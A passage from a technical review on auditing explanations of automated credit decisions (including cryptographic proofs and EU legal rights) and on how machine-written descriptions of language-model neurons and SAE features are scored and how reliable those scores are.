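The theorem doesn't show how small the regions of real explainers are. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg first study this with a constructed example. All cases lie on three concentric spheres of nearly the same size, and the model makes one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite one on the other two. For any linear rule applied to a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of factors. With 20 factors, that is less than one case in a billion.

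For images, they argue more informally that a heatmap is so specific to one picture that the rule it implies would fail on almost any other. They expect anchors to be auditable for tables with few columns.

They conclude that groups of users are "never in the position to audit explanations", which is stronger than what they prove. They show that for any auditor, some model and explainer will defeat it, but not how often a real lender's letters would do so. Even so, passing the audit would not clear the lender, because explanations can match the model closely and still mislead people in some targeted way.

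### What would make the audit easier

The most important assumption is that cases arrive at random. If the auditor could choose them, it could generate cases inside the region a particular letter covers. By a standard statistical bound, about 740 such cases are enough to estimate a rule's error rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, whether the region holds a tenth of all applicants or a millionth. But the lender would have to answer 740 invented applications for each letter, and the auditor would have to know what realistic applications in that region look like.

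A regulator could also require larger regions, by making every explanation state its region and setting a minimum share of applicants that the region must cover. In the illustration, a rule that restricts only three factors to half their range, and leaves the other 17 free, covers one applicant in eight. A pool of 10,000 letters would then contain about 1,250 cases to test the rule on, enough to estimate its error rate to within four percentage points. However, a simple rule will be wrong more often over a wider region. A rule that covers only the applicant herself is always right, but she learns nothing from it beyond the decision.

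Regions are often less empty than the illustration suggests. Real input factors are correlated and cases cluster, so a region around a typical applicant may hold far more than one person in a million. And since λ describes the smallest region, an auditor who only checks letters with well-populated regions could need fewer cases. But a dishonest lender might respond by giving its worst explanations to unusual applicants.

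Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend a third-party auditor with more access to the model, possibly including its full specification or its training data. They leave open which kinds of access would be enough. In the published version of their paper, they also mention explainers that supply a mathematical proof that each explanation is correct, and they name SHAP as a method that future work should cover.

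### Using explanations to test the model

Explanations can save an auditor a lot of work if the auditor trusts them. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who checks whether a model is sensitive to one input factor, such as the applicant's postcode. The auditor chooses which applications to submit and receives a decision and a truthful explanation for each. The model is sensitive to the postcode if two applications that differ only in postcode get different decisions. Two such applications are called an incoherent pair, and the postcode is the forbidden factor.

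Without explanations, the auditor can submit such pairs at random. If 1% of pairs conflict, the auditor needs 459 pairs for a 99% chance of finding a conflict. How much explanations reduce this work depends on their type.

Counterfactuals help most when the model is linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum with a cut-off, as the lender's points formula does. One query is then enough, provided the counterfactual is the nearest possible application that gets the opposite decision. Our applicant scores 25 and needs 40. If distance is measured in thousands of pounds and in years, her nearest counterfactual has about £1,070 more income, £2,140 less debt and 3.2 more years in the job. These changes are in the proportion 1 to −2 to 3, the same as the weights in the formula. A factor with no weight would not change, so the auditor only has to check whether the postcode did.

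The trick doesn't work with the counterfactuals an applicant would find useful. Paying off £7,500 of debt would also get her the loan, but an auditor who applied the same reasoning to a letter telling her so would wrongly conclude that income doesn't count. Lenders also have a reason to withhold exact nearest counterfactuals, because a single one reveals where the boundary between approval and refusal lies for everyone.

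Yadav and colleagues also studied anchors for linear models and decision paths for decision trees. A decision path lists the tests that the tree applied to a case to reach its decision, so a postcode in the path shows that the tree uses postcodes.

| Explanation and model | Queries in the worst case | Queries in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual, linear model | 1 | Not tested |
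| Anchor, linear model | About as many as without explanations | Fewer than half as many on census income data |
| Decision path, decision tree | Proportional to the number of nodes in the tree | 2 to 54 on average |
| No explanation, decision tree | Inversely proportional to the share of pairs that conflict | 9 to 905 on average |

In the worst case, an anchor covers only cases whose decisions the auditor could already have worked out, but typical anchors are more informative. For decision trees, the largest absolute saving in queries was on a 1,030-node tree that predicted credit defaults. The auditor needed 54 queries on average to find that the tree was sensitive to the customer's sex, compared with 905 when testing random pairs.

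Most of this advantage disappears if the provider may be lying. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor cannot detect a provider that answers every query with a different model from the one it uses for decisions. They suggest giving the model to a trusted third party who answers the queries instead. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, the auditor has to verify the explanations first. Checking an anchor's stated accuracy to within 1% takes on the order of 10,000 cases. Testing random pairs would reveal a 1% sensitivity with on the order of 100 pairs and no explanations, so Yadav and colleagues advise an auditor who suspects lies to ignore the anchors.

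A counterfactual is easier to check in one respect, because the auditor can submit it and see whether the decision changes. But for some kinds of model, it can be computationally hard to show that no application closer to the original would also change the decision.

### Proving that an explanation was computed as promised

Cryptography offers a way to check explanations without revealing the model. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built a system that lets a bank prove to each customer that it computed her LIME explanation correctly.

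The system combines two standard tools. A commitment is a short string that the bank publishes before it receives any applications. The string reveals nothing about the model's weights, but the bank cannot later claim that it stands for different weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the bank convince the customer that a calculation on the weights gave a particular result, without showing her the weights.

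When the customer applies, she also sends a random number. The bank combines it with a random number of its own, to which it has already committed, and uses the result to generate the altered copies of her application that LIME needs, so neither side can choose copies that suit it. The bank then proves that it generated the copies in this way, that the committed model gave the stated decisions on them, and that LIME's weighted sum fits those decisions to within a small margin of the best possible fit. The proof allows this margin because solving for the best sum inside it would be slow.

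Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets with 14 to 23 input factors, using 300 altered copies per explanation. On a server with 64 processors, generating a proof for a neural network took up to about 1.5 minutes. Checking it took the customer at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was at most 13 kilobytes. They also tested a variant of LIME that first finds a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model there. This helps with applicants far from the decision boundary, whose altered copies might all get the same decision, giving LIME no difference to explain. Proofs for that variant took 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17 minutes for the equivalent standard version.

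A small lender could manage this much computation. At 1.17 minutes each, one such server would need 81 days to process 100,000 refusals one after another. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 neurons each, and the other models were forests of five or six decision trees, so the results give little idea of how much computation the proofs would need for a language model that reads an applicant's whole file. Converting the neural networks to the number format that the proofs require also lowered their accuracy by about 1%.

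The proof prevents the bank from deciding by one rule and explaining another, as the bouncer does. It also stops the bank from using different models for different customers or adjusting LIME's settings to get a more convenient explanation. However, it shows only that the bank ran LIME correctly. If LIME's weighted sum approximates the model poorly near this applicant, the explanation she receives is misleading even though the proof is valid.

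The proof also doesn't help if the bank corrupted the model before committing to it. Preventing that would require a proof of how the bank trained the model, which Yadav and colleagues leave to other work. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes such a proof for XGBoost, the tree-based method from the malnutrition study. It shows that a committed model came from running the stated training procedure on a dataset the provider has also committed to. The dataset stays hidden, so customers would still have to trust that the bank had chosen it fairly.

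### What European law lets a recipient check

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case about the refused mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The court requires a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so the explanation must be faithful. A plausible rule that merely fits the customer's case would not be enough. The court also refers to how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which comes close to asking for a counterfactual.

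Companies can still object that the information contains trade secrets. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must then turn to an authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed proceeding.

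The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a second right. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including ones that assess creditworthiness. A person who believes the decision harmed them can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

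It is unclear when people can start to use Article 86. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it postpones the obligations for many high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment, until December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* describes the new dates as applying to Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Unless the Omnibus moved Article 86 separately, its start date would still be 2 August 2026. However, Chapter III also contains the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until those rules apply.

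An applicant who uses either right can check the facts about herself. If the lender must name the personal data it used, she can compare that data with her own records and may find, for instance, that the lender counted a debt she has already repaid. If the explanation includes a counterfactual, she can test it by making the change it describes and applying again, unless the lender has replaced the model in the meantime.

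The applicant cannot check whether the lender applied the principles it describes, because she receives only one decision and one explanation. A court or authority is better placed to check if it has the power to make the lender run the model on altered applications. Applicants could also pool the explanations obtained under these rights and look for conflicts. But neither law requires an explanation to state the region it covers or a condition that guarantees the decision, and explanations that state neither may contain nothing that could conflict.

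## How machine-written descriptions of a model's internal features are scored

Unlike the applicant, a lender's developers have access to its model, but the model has too many neurons and SAE features to describe or check by hand. Automated interpretability uses language models for both tasks.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, and to score its own descriptions. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a short announcement under the same title, the company puts the number of neurons at 307,200 and concedes that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Most later work applies the same procedure to SAE features:

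1. Run the model on a large body of text and record where each neuron or SAE feature is active, and how strongly.
2. Show an explainer some of the texts that activate it, with the active tokens marked, and have the explainer write a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description to another language model, the scorer, which uses it to predict activity on texts that the explainer has not seen. The better the predictions, the higher the score.

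Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) published an open-source version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, receives 40 extracts of 32 tokens each. One of the examples in its instructions marks the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and its sample answer is that the feature responds to common idioms in positive text.

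The description depends heavily on which extracts the explainer is given. Bills and colleagues used the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activated a neuron most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that such top examples tend to produce descriptions that are too narrow. For one SAE feature, the top examples led to a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of activity showed that the feature also responded to "buff" and to the television character Buffy, and the resulting description scored 0.93 on one test, compared with 0.74 for the first. The top examples worked better for a feature for food and leftovers. They made the pattern obvious, while the wider sample produced a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored only slightly above chance.

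Some features never get a description because they don't activate in the sampled text. In a sample of ten million tokens, 15% of the SAE features in one large collection for Gemma 2 9B were never active, although using longer extracts reduced this to 5%.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

A description that is too narrow has low recall, meaning it covers only a small share of the texts that activate the feature. One that is too broad has low precision, meaning only a small share of the texts it covers activate the feature.

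Bills and colleagues scored descriptions by simulation. The scorer reads the description and a text, and predicts the neuron's activity at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted activity *s* and the true activity *a* over all tokens *i*:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

where s̄ and ā are the averages. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0. The scale drops out, so a scorer that predicts exactly half the true activity everywhere also gets 1.

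Detection is simpler. The scorer reads the description and several whole texts, and answers yes or no for each one: does this text activate the feature? EleutherAI, the non-profit research group where Paulo works, introduced detection in a 2024 post that tested each description on 50 activating texts and 20 others. With such uneven groups, a scorer that always answered yes would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy, which for two groups is:

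balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of other texts rejected)

A scorer that always answers yes gets 0.5, the same as one that guesses.

In fuzzing, the scorer receives texts with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description. In EleutherAI's version, all the texts activate the feature, but in two out of every seven the marks are on the wrong tokens. Fuzzing tests whether the description identifies the right tokens, whereas detection tests whether it identifies the right kind of text.

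EleutherAI illustrates the two failures with an SAE feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". For simplicity, suppose the feature is active on "stop" only after "don't", and the explainer's whole description is "the word stop". An auditor tests the description on five activating texts and five non-activating ones. Three of the non-activating texts are near misses that contain "stop" in another context, such as "bus stop". In detection, the scorer accepts all five activating texts but rejects only two of the others, so the balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. If the auditor had picked the non-activating texts at random, probably none would have contained "stop", and the same description would have scored 1.0.

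The table gives the equivalent results for the other two scores. Its results hold if each text has 32 tokens, the feature is equally active each time, and the scorer applies the description perfectly. The costs are Paulo and colleagues' estimates for scoring 100,000 SAE features on 100 texts each with Llama 70B.

| Score | With three near misses | With random texts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.79 | 1.0 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
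| Detection | 0.7 | 1.0 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | 1.0 | 1.0 | $676 |

Fuzzing misses the fault because every "stop" in its texts comes after "don't" and the wrong marks are on other words. Paulo and colleagues report the same weakness in practice. A description about verbs that link a subject to further information scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it was right about which words were active but too vague about where they were active.

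Simulation can penalise a broad description, but in practice it mostly rewards recall, because testers usually run it on strongly activating texts plus a few random ones. It also requires more exact predictions than fuzzing. A description of web addresses that contain query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which part of the address activated the feature.

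The higher simulation price applies when the scorer predicts one token at a time. The cheaper method makes all the predictions in one pass, but it requires probabilities that the providers of leading closed models don't release. For the five million SAE features in Qwen-Scope, detection would cost about $30,000 and token-by-token simulation over $900,000. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing the descriptions costs $200 per million features, so even detection costs about 30 times as much as writing the descriptions it checks.

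Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted texts, on a four-point scale. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). But the scale ran from "not related to the text" to a full description of the active tokens, with no option for a text that fits the description but leaves the feature inactive. The ratings therefore can't show which score is best at identifying descriptions that are too broad.

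### Choosing the texts that should not match

A tester who uses random negatives will rarely catch a description that is too broad. Huang, Geiger and colleagues made this point about simulation in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). In the "stop" example, if one text in 1,000 contains "stop" without "don't", a sample of five random texts will include a near miss only about once in 200 tries. Paulo and colleagues say that random negatives in their own tests also can't show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a particular context.

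Balanced accuracy can also be high when precision is low, if the feature is rare. Most SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of the data. Suppose a feature is active in one text in 1,000, and its description matches all of those texts and 1% of the rest. The description's balanced accuracy is 0.995, but only about 9% of the texts it matches activate the feature. If an auditor used that description to search for loan files that activate the feature, most of the files they found would not activate it.

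The remedy is to include near misses, which are texts that almost contain the concept and are harder to obtain. EleutherAI tried taking them from texts that activate a similar SAE feature, but its method did not properly account for features that are active together, and it left the results in an appendix. It also suggested replacing the word that activates the feature with a synonym that doesn't. According to EleutherAI, language models in 2024 could not reliably write near misses.

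A score based only on near misses would also be misleading, because few ordinary texts are so hard to classify. In the example, 0.7 and 1.0 are both correct, but for different populations of text. An auditor needs many random negatives to test whether the description can pick out the feature's texts in ordinary data, and near misses to test whether it states the right rule. Testers should therefore report how they chose the negatives when they publish a score.

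### Scoring by intervention

A description can predict when a neuron is active without explaining what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help the model count sentences. The description "full stops" would get the same score in both cases.

To test whether a description captures what matters for the output, researchers can change the neuron's activity and watch the result. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, explain how Bills and colleagues did this. The tester replaces the neuron's true activity with the activity that the scorer predicted from the description, lets the model continue, and measures how far its output probabilities move. The score compares that shift with the shift from replacing the activity with its average:

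ablation score = 1 − (average shift with predicted activity / average shift with average activity)

The score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. This method took a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

Paulo and colleagues use intervention for a different kind of description, one of what the feature makes the model write. They give the model a prompt and let it write up to eight tokens twice, once normally and once with the feature's activity turned up. A scorer then reads each continuation and estimates the probability of the description *z*, as the ending of a sentence about what the passage contains more of than usual. The score is

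S = average of log p(z | text with the feature turned up) − average of log p(z | normal text)

If the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 1% after the normal text and 8% after the text written under the intervention, that prompt contributes log 8, or about 2.1, to the score. A vague description scores low because it is about as likely after either text. The tester also has to fix how strongly the intervention changes the model's output, because a strong enough intervention makes the model write the same thing every time, which is easy to describe.

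In one case, turning up an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words related to reputation, though the texts that activated the feature had no simple pattern. Across features, the intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score, so some features that look uninterpretable from their inputs have effects that are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues don't give a price for computing the intervention score. The model under study must generate 60 short continuations per feature, plus trial runs to set the intervention strength, whereas the other scores need only that model's recorded activity.

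Precision and recall don't apply directly to this score, because it isn't based on sorting texts. The score doesn't measure when the feature is active, so a complete account also needs a test that does.

### Are GPT-4's descriptions true of GPT-2 XL?

Huang and colleagues ran an early independent test of the descriptions that Bills and colleagues had published. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which were the top 0.6%. OpenAI had said that, according to GPT-4, the descriptions in this top group accounted for most of the neurons' strongest activity.

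In their "observational mode", Huang and colleagues took each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all the texts that fit it and no others. To test whether the neuron is active on texts that fit, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence. To test whether it is also active on texts that don't fit, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those passages fit the description. They also checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

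The average precision was 0.64, meaning that a neuron stayed inactive on about a third of the phrases that fitted its description. The average recall was 0.50, so about half of the phrases that activated a neuron did not fit its description. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence, inactive on "Thursday" in another, and active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Within this group, descriptions with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1), although all the scores fell between 0.8 and 1.

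These results are compatible with the high simulation scores, because each of those scores came from only ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues instead generated test phrases from the description, which reveals much more quickly when a description is too broad. If they had tested the description "the word stop" this way, most of the test phrases would have contained "stop" without "don't".

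In the intervention mode, Huang and colleagues tested whether the model uses the neurons for the concept in the description. For example, the model should complete the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The tester runs the model on the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023, records the activity of the neurons described as responding to years, and copies it into the run with 2023. If the model uses those neurons for the year, its answer should change to 2001. They ran similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, concepts that covered 27% of all the descriptions.

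Choosing neurons by GPT-4's descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers. There, the descriptions did better than chance but far worse than simply choosing the neurons whose activity correlated best with the relevant words. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect, so the descriptions missed relevant neurons that did exist. Using individual neurons as the unit was also part of the problem, because no single neuron was found in any task that could change the model's behaviour by itself.

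Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had already said that their method describes neurons only in terms of the input, not their effects. The intervention results therefore count more against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit than against what the team claimed. The observational results are more damaging to those claims because they test whether the descriptions match the inputs that activate the neurons.

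Some descriptions are also too ambiguous to be clearly true or false. Over 30% contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron responds to "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether lasagne should activate it. Another description reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. A scorer has to settle such questions before predicting when the neuron activates, and two scorers may settle them differently. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language, although few people could then read them.

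### Trained explainers

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce improved the descriptions by using the score to select them. They described all 458,752 neurons in the main processing layers of Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, an explainer wrote 25 candidate descriptions, a simulator scored them, and the team kept only the highest-scoring one in the published database. For one neuron, the scores of five candidates ranged from 0.01 for a remark about technical documentation to 0.86 for a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB".

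Scoring so many candidates is affordable only with a cheap simulator. Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict a neuron's activity directly from a description and a text, without long instructions or examples. They also trained the explainer on the descriptions that had scored best in an earlier round. The whole process cost about $0.046 per neuron, or about $21,000 for all the neurons in the model being described.

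The machine descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a sample of the neurons. This is weak evidence that the machine descriptions are better. For each neuron, Choi and colleagues had chosen the machine description that a simulator rated highest, and as EleutherAI notes, people don't necessarily write descriptions with such scores in mind. Each description was also tested on 20 texts that activated the neuron most strongly and only five random ones, so it could be too broad without its score falling much.

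### An agent that describes both ends

The most recent explainers can run their own experiments. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) introduced DAFI, an agent that writes three descriptions of each SAE feature: what activates it, what it makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. If a description fails its test, the agent works out what went wrong, collects more evidence and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

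For the first description, a language model writes some prompts that should activate the feature and some near misses that should not. If A is the share of the first group that activates it and B is the share of the second that doesn't, the input score is 2AB/(A + B). A description that is too broad lowers A. Suppose only two of ten prompts written for "the word stop" happen to have "don't" before "stop" and so activate the feature, while near misses such as "halt" never do. Then A is 0.2, B is 1 and the score is 0.33, much lower than the 0.7 from detection. A description that is too narrow lowers B instead. If the feature were also active after "won't", a near miss for "stop after don't", such as "won't stop", would activate it.

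For the second description, DAFI turns the feature up and records which tokens become more likely and which become less likely. The output score is the share of the increase in probability that falls on tokens the description covers, minus a penalty for covered tokens that became less likely. For the third description, a language model rates how well the evidence supports the proposed connection on a five-point scale.

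Liu and colleagues tested DAFI on Gemma 2 2B. On 100 SAE features, its input score was 91%, compared with 78% for an earlier agent, and its output score was 67%, compared with 28% for an earlier method that describes only effects. On a set of 250 features, refinement raised the share of descriptions that passed all three tests from 8% to 80%. Some of that rise may come from fitting the tests, since the agent revises its descriptions until they pass, and the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote and judged them. Judgments by GPT-5.6 Sol matched 87% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass-or-fail decisions on effects and 80% of those on connections.

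Two researchers also rated 40 of the features without seeing the scores. Their ratings of the proposed connection had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with DAFI's score, and their pass-or-fail decisions matched DAFI's in 95% and 92.5% of cases. The researchers agreed with each other only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.87. They were judging whether the connection was plausible, so the result shows that the language model can stand in for an expert reader, but not that the connection is true of Gemma.

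Where the first two descriptions both passed, they had the same meaning for only 29% of features. One feature is active on text about tourism and makes the model more likely to write the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another is active on the word "progress" but makes the model more likely to write British forms such as "whilst", which have no apparent connection to it. The exact proportions are uncertain, because the two researchers who classified these relations agreed only 70% of the time. Still, a developer who finds a feature labelled "overdue payments" active on a refused applicant's file can't assume that it pushes the lender's model towards refusal.

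DAFI used an average of 758,000 tokens per feature, more than 40 times as many as detection needs to score a description on 100 texts. Using that many tokens is practical for a few features that an auditor already has reason to suspect, but not for millions.

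## How far those scores can be trusted

A developer who uses description scores to compare two SAEs or find well-described features needs the scores to be reliable and valid. A score is reliable if it stays about the same when someone repeats the test with equally suitable texts or an equally capable explainer. It is valid if it measures how well the description fits the feature, rather than a quirk of the test's design.

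### Repeating the test

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested reliability on SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 features in each experiment and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- **Corpus:** two collections of general web text (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia, or program code from GitHub.
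- **Draw:** five random samples of ten texts, taken from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Wording:** the original description or one of three paraphrases.

They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth score called purity. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept. The score is high if the texts that express the concept are also the ones that activate the feature most strongly.

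To measure reliability, they calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose one feature scores 0.9 on every draw and another scores 0.5 on every draw. All the variation is between features, so the ICC is 1. If both features instead score 0.9 or 0.5 at random on each draw, the ICC is about 0, and you can't tell from a single draw which has the better description. Estimates of the ICC can also be slightly negative. By convention, an ICC of 0.75 or more is good and one below 0.5 is poor.

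Each cell of the table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

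Detection scores were reliable when the explainer changed, with an ICC of 0.846 on Apertus-8B. But no score was reliable across draws, with simulation near zero on both models. For one feature, all five draws produced nearly identical descriptions, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. So a developer can't confirm that a score is stable by checking that the description stays the same.

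The average simulation score on Pythia-160M also ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. Averaging over more than 200 features would largely cancel out independent noise in each one, so something that affected many features at once must have changed between draws. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation to the texts used for scoring but don't say what about those texts caused it.

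The features' scores moved by different amounts, which changed their ranking too. For simulation, detection and purity, the top-ten lists from different draws overlapped about as little as two lists picked at random from 250 features, which share 0.4 features on average. But when only the wording changed, about nine of the top ten features for simulation and detection on Apertus-8B stayed the same.

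Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against using it alone. However, their fuzzing scores on Pythia-160M averaged only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. When scores differ so little between features, even slight noise produces a low ICC, so the problem may be their version of the test rather than fuzzing in general.

They also scored three designs of SAE, to see whether the scores can support the comparisons that researchers use them for. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 50% of the variation in scores, the corpus for 38% and the SAE design for 2%. The design's largest share was 15%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 46%. (These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives slightly different ones.)

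Some of the variation between corpora comes from the features and not the scoring procedure, since a feature that responds to legal prose can be expected to score differently on program code. But the top tens also differed between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The study used one scorer and one layer of each model, so other set-ups may be more stable. Still, a developer who scores two SAEs once each, on one corpus and one draw, can't attribute a small difference in score to the SAEs' designs.

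Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test on several draws before drawing conclusions. They treat a score as unreliable if its ICC is below 0.5, or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. All four scores had an ICC below 0.5 across draws on both models.

### Scoring without the description

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 random SAE features from the language model GPT-2 small. The runs came from Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse SAE features and their descriptions. In each run, a model, almost always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, judged whether the marked tokens in each text fitted the description. The average balanced accuracy was 0.838. A rule that ignores the description and counts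 a text as fitting whenever its ninth token is marked scored 0.979.

The rule works because of how the software prepares the texts. It cuts each one to 17 tokens, usually with the most active token in the middle, in ninth place. In texts that activate the feature, it marks the most active tokens, which nearly always include the ninth. This version of fuzzing takes its negatives from texts that don't activate the feature, where the software marks tokens at random. But it restarts the random number generator from the same point each time, so the marks land in the same places in every text, and almost never on the ninth token. The negatives also have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. A rule that uses only the number of marks scored 0.969.

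Chen found similar cues elsewhere, including in the current version of EleutherAI's scoring software. By default, this version no longer centres the texts, but it always marks the same position in the negatives. A rule based on that position scored 0.978.

The simulation data that OpenAI published for GPT-2 XL contains a different cue, because the five texts that activate each neuron most strongly come first. Predicting activity throughout those five texts and none in the rest gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it can't have used this cue. But the result shows that a scorer can beat GPT-4 on simulation without distinguishing between tokens in the same text, even though simulation, unlike detection, is supposed to test judgments about individual tokens.

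The headline figure of 0.979 is somewhat uncertain because Neuronpedia did not store which tokens had marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks in the negatives were instead spread randomly, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not clearly better than chance. This uncertainty doesn't affect the rule based on the number of marks, because that rule doesn't depend on their positions in the negatives.

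It is also unclear whether the language models used these cues. Chen looked at the first 50 features for cases where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer, and found 16 for each of three scorers. The scorers accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating texts that had no central mark, and rejected all five negatives that had one. That suggests they weren't following the rule, but 16 cases are too few to settle it. The scorers did better on features where the number of marks was a good guide. They may have used that cue, or those features may have been easier to judge.

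Chen then tested whether the position cue changes which features score highest. The scorer, a commercial model called Jev that chooses between stated options, ran simulation on 49 features. Its average score was 0.478 on the Neuronpedia texts and 0.331 on longer texts cut at random points, where the middle token has no special status. The two sets of texts differed in other ways, so the cue may not explain the whole drop. The rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and a test that Chen had specified in advance did not show that the cue had reordered the features. With one scorer and 49 features, that test could easily have missed a partial reordering.

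A more direct check is to give the scorer a description that belongs to another feature. On the texts cut at random points, this reduced Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013, and the score of an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 0.194 to 0.019, so the scores on those texts did depend on the descriptions. Chen used stored answers for the scorers on Neuronpedia, so this check does not cover them.

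Chen recommends reporting, beside every score, the best result any rule can achieve on the same items without the description. A score is evidence about the description only if it is higher than that result and loses its advantage when another feature's description is swapped in. Better test items also help. On the texts cut at random points, the best rule based on a single position scored only 0.015. For fuzzing, Chen proves that if the marks in the negatives follow the same pattern as those in the activating texts, no rule based on the marks alone can be expected to beat chance. Chen did not build such a test, and nobody else has tried it yet.

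By this standard, the 0.838 on Neuronpedia is not evidence that the descriptions are good. It isn't evidence that they are bad either.

### Expert descriptions and low scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared scores with human judgement in a project for the SPAR research programme's autumn 2025 cohort. They ran Delphi, EleutherAI's now-standard software for describing and scoring SAE features, on the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, then judged each description by hand. A good description had to cover most of the feature's activity, be brief, survive tests with edge cases, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect the feature had on the model's output.

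Nineteen of the 50 explanations failed. Seven covered the wrong range of texts. Another seven described the input when the feature seemed to be about what the model would write next. Three were unclear or too long, including one that used 89 words where 14 would do. Only two were plainly false. One was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".

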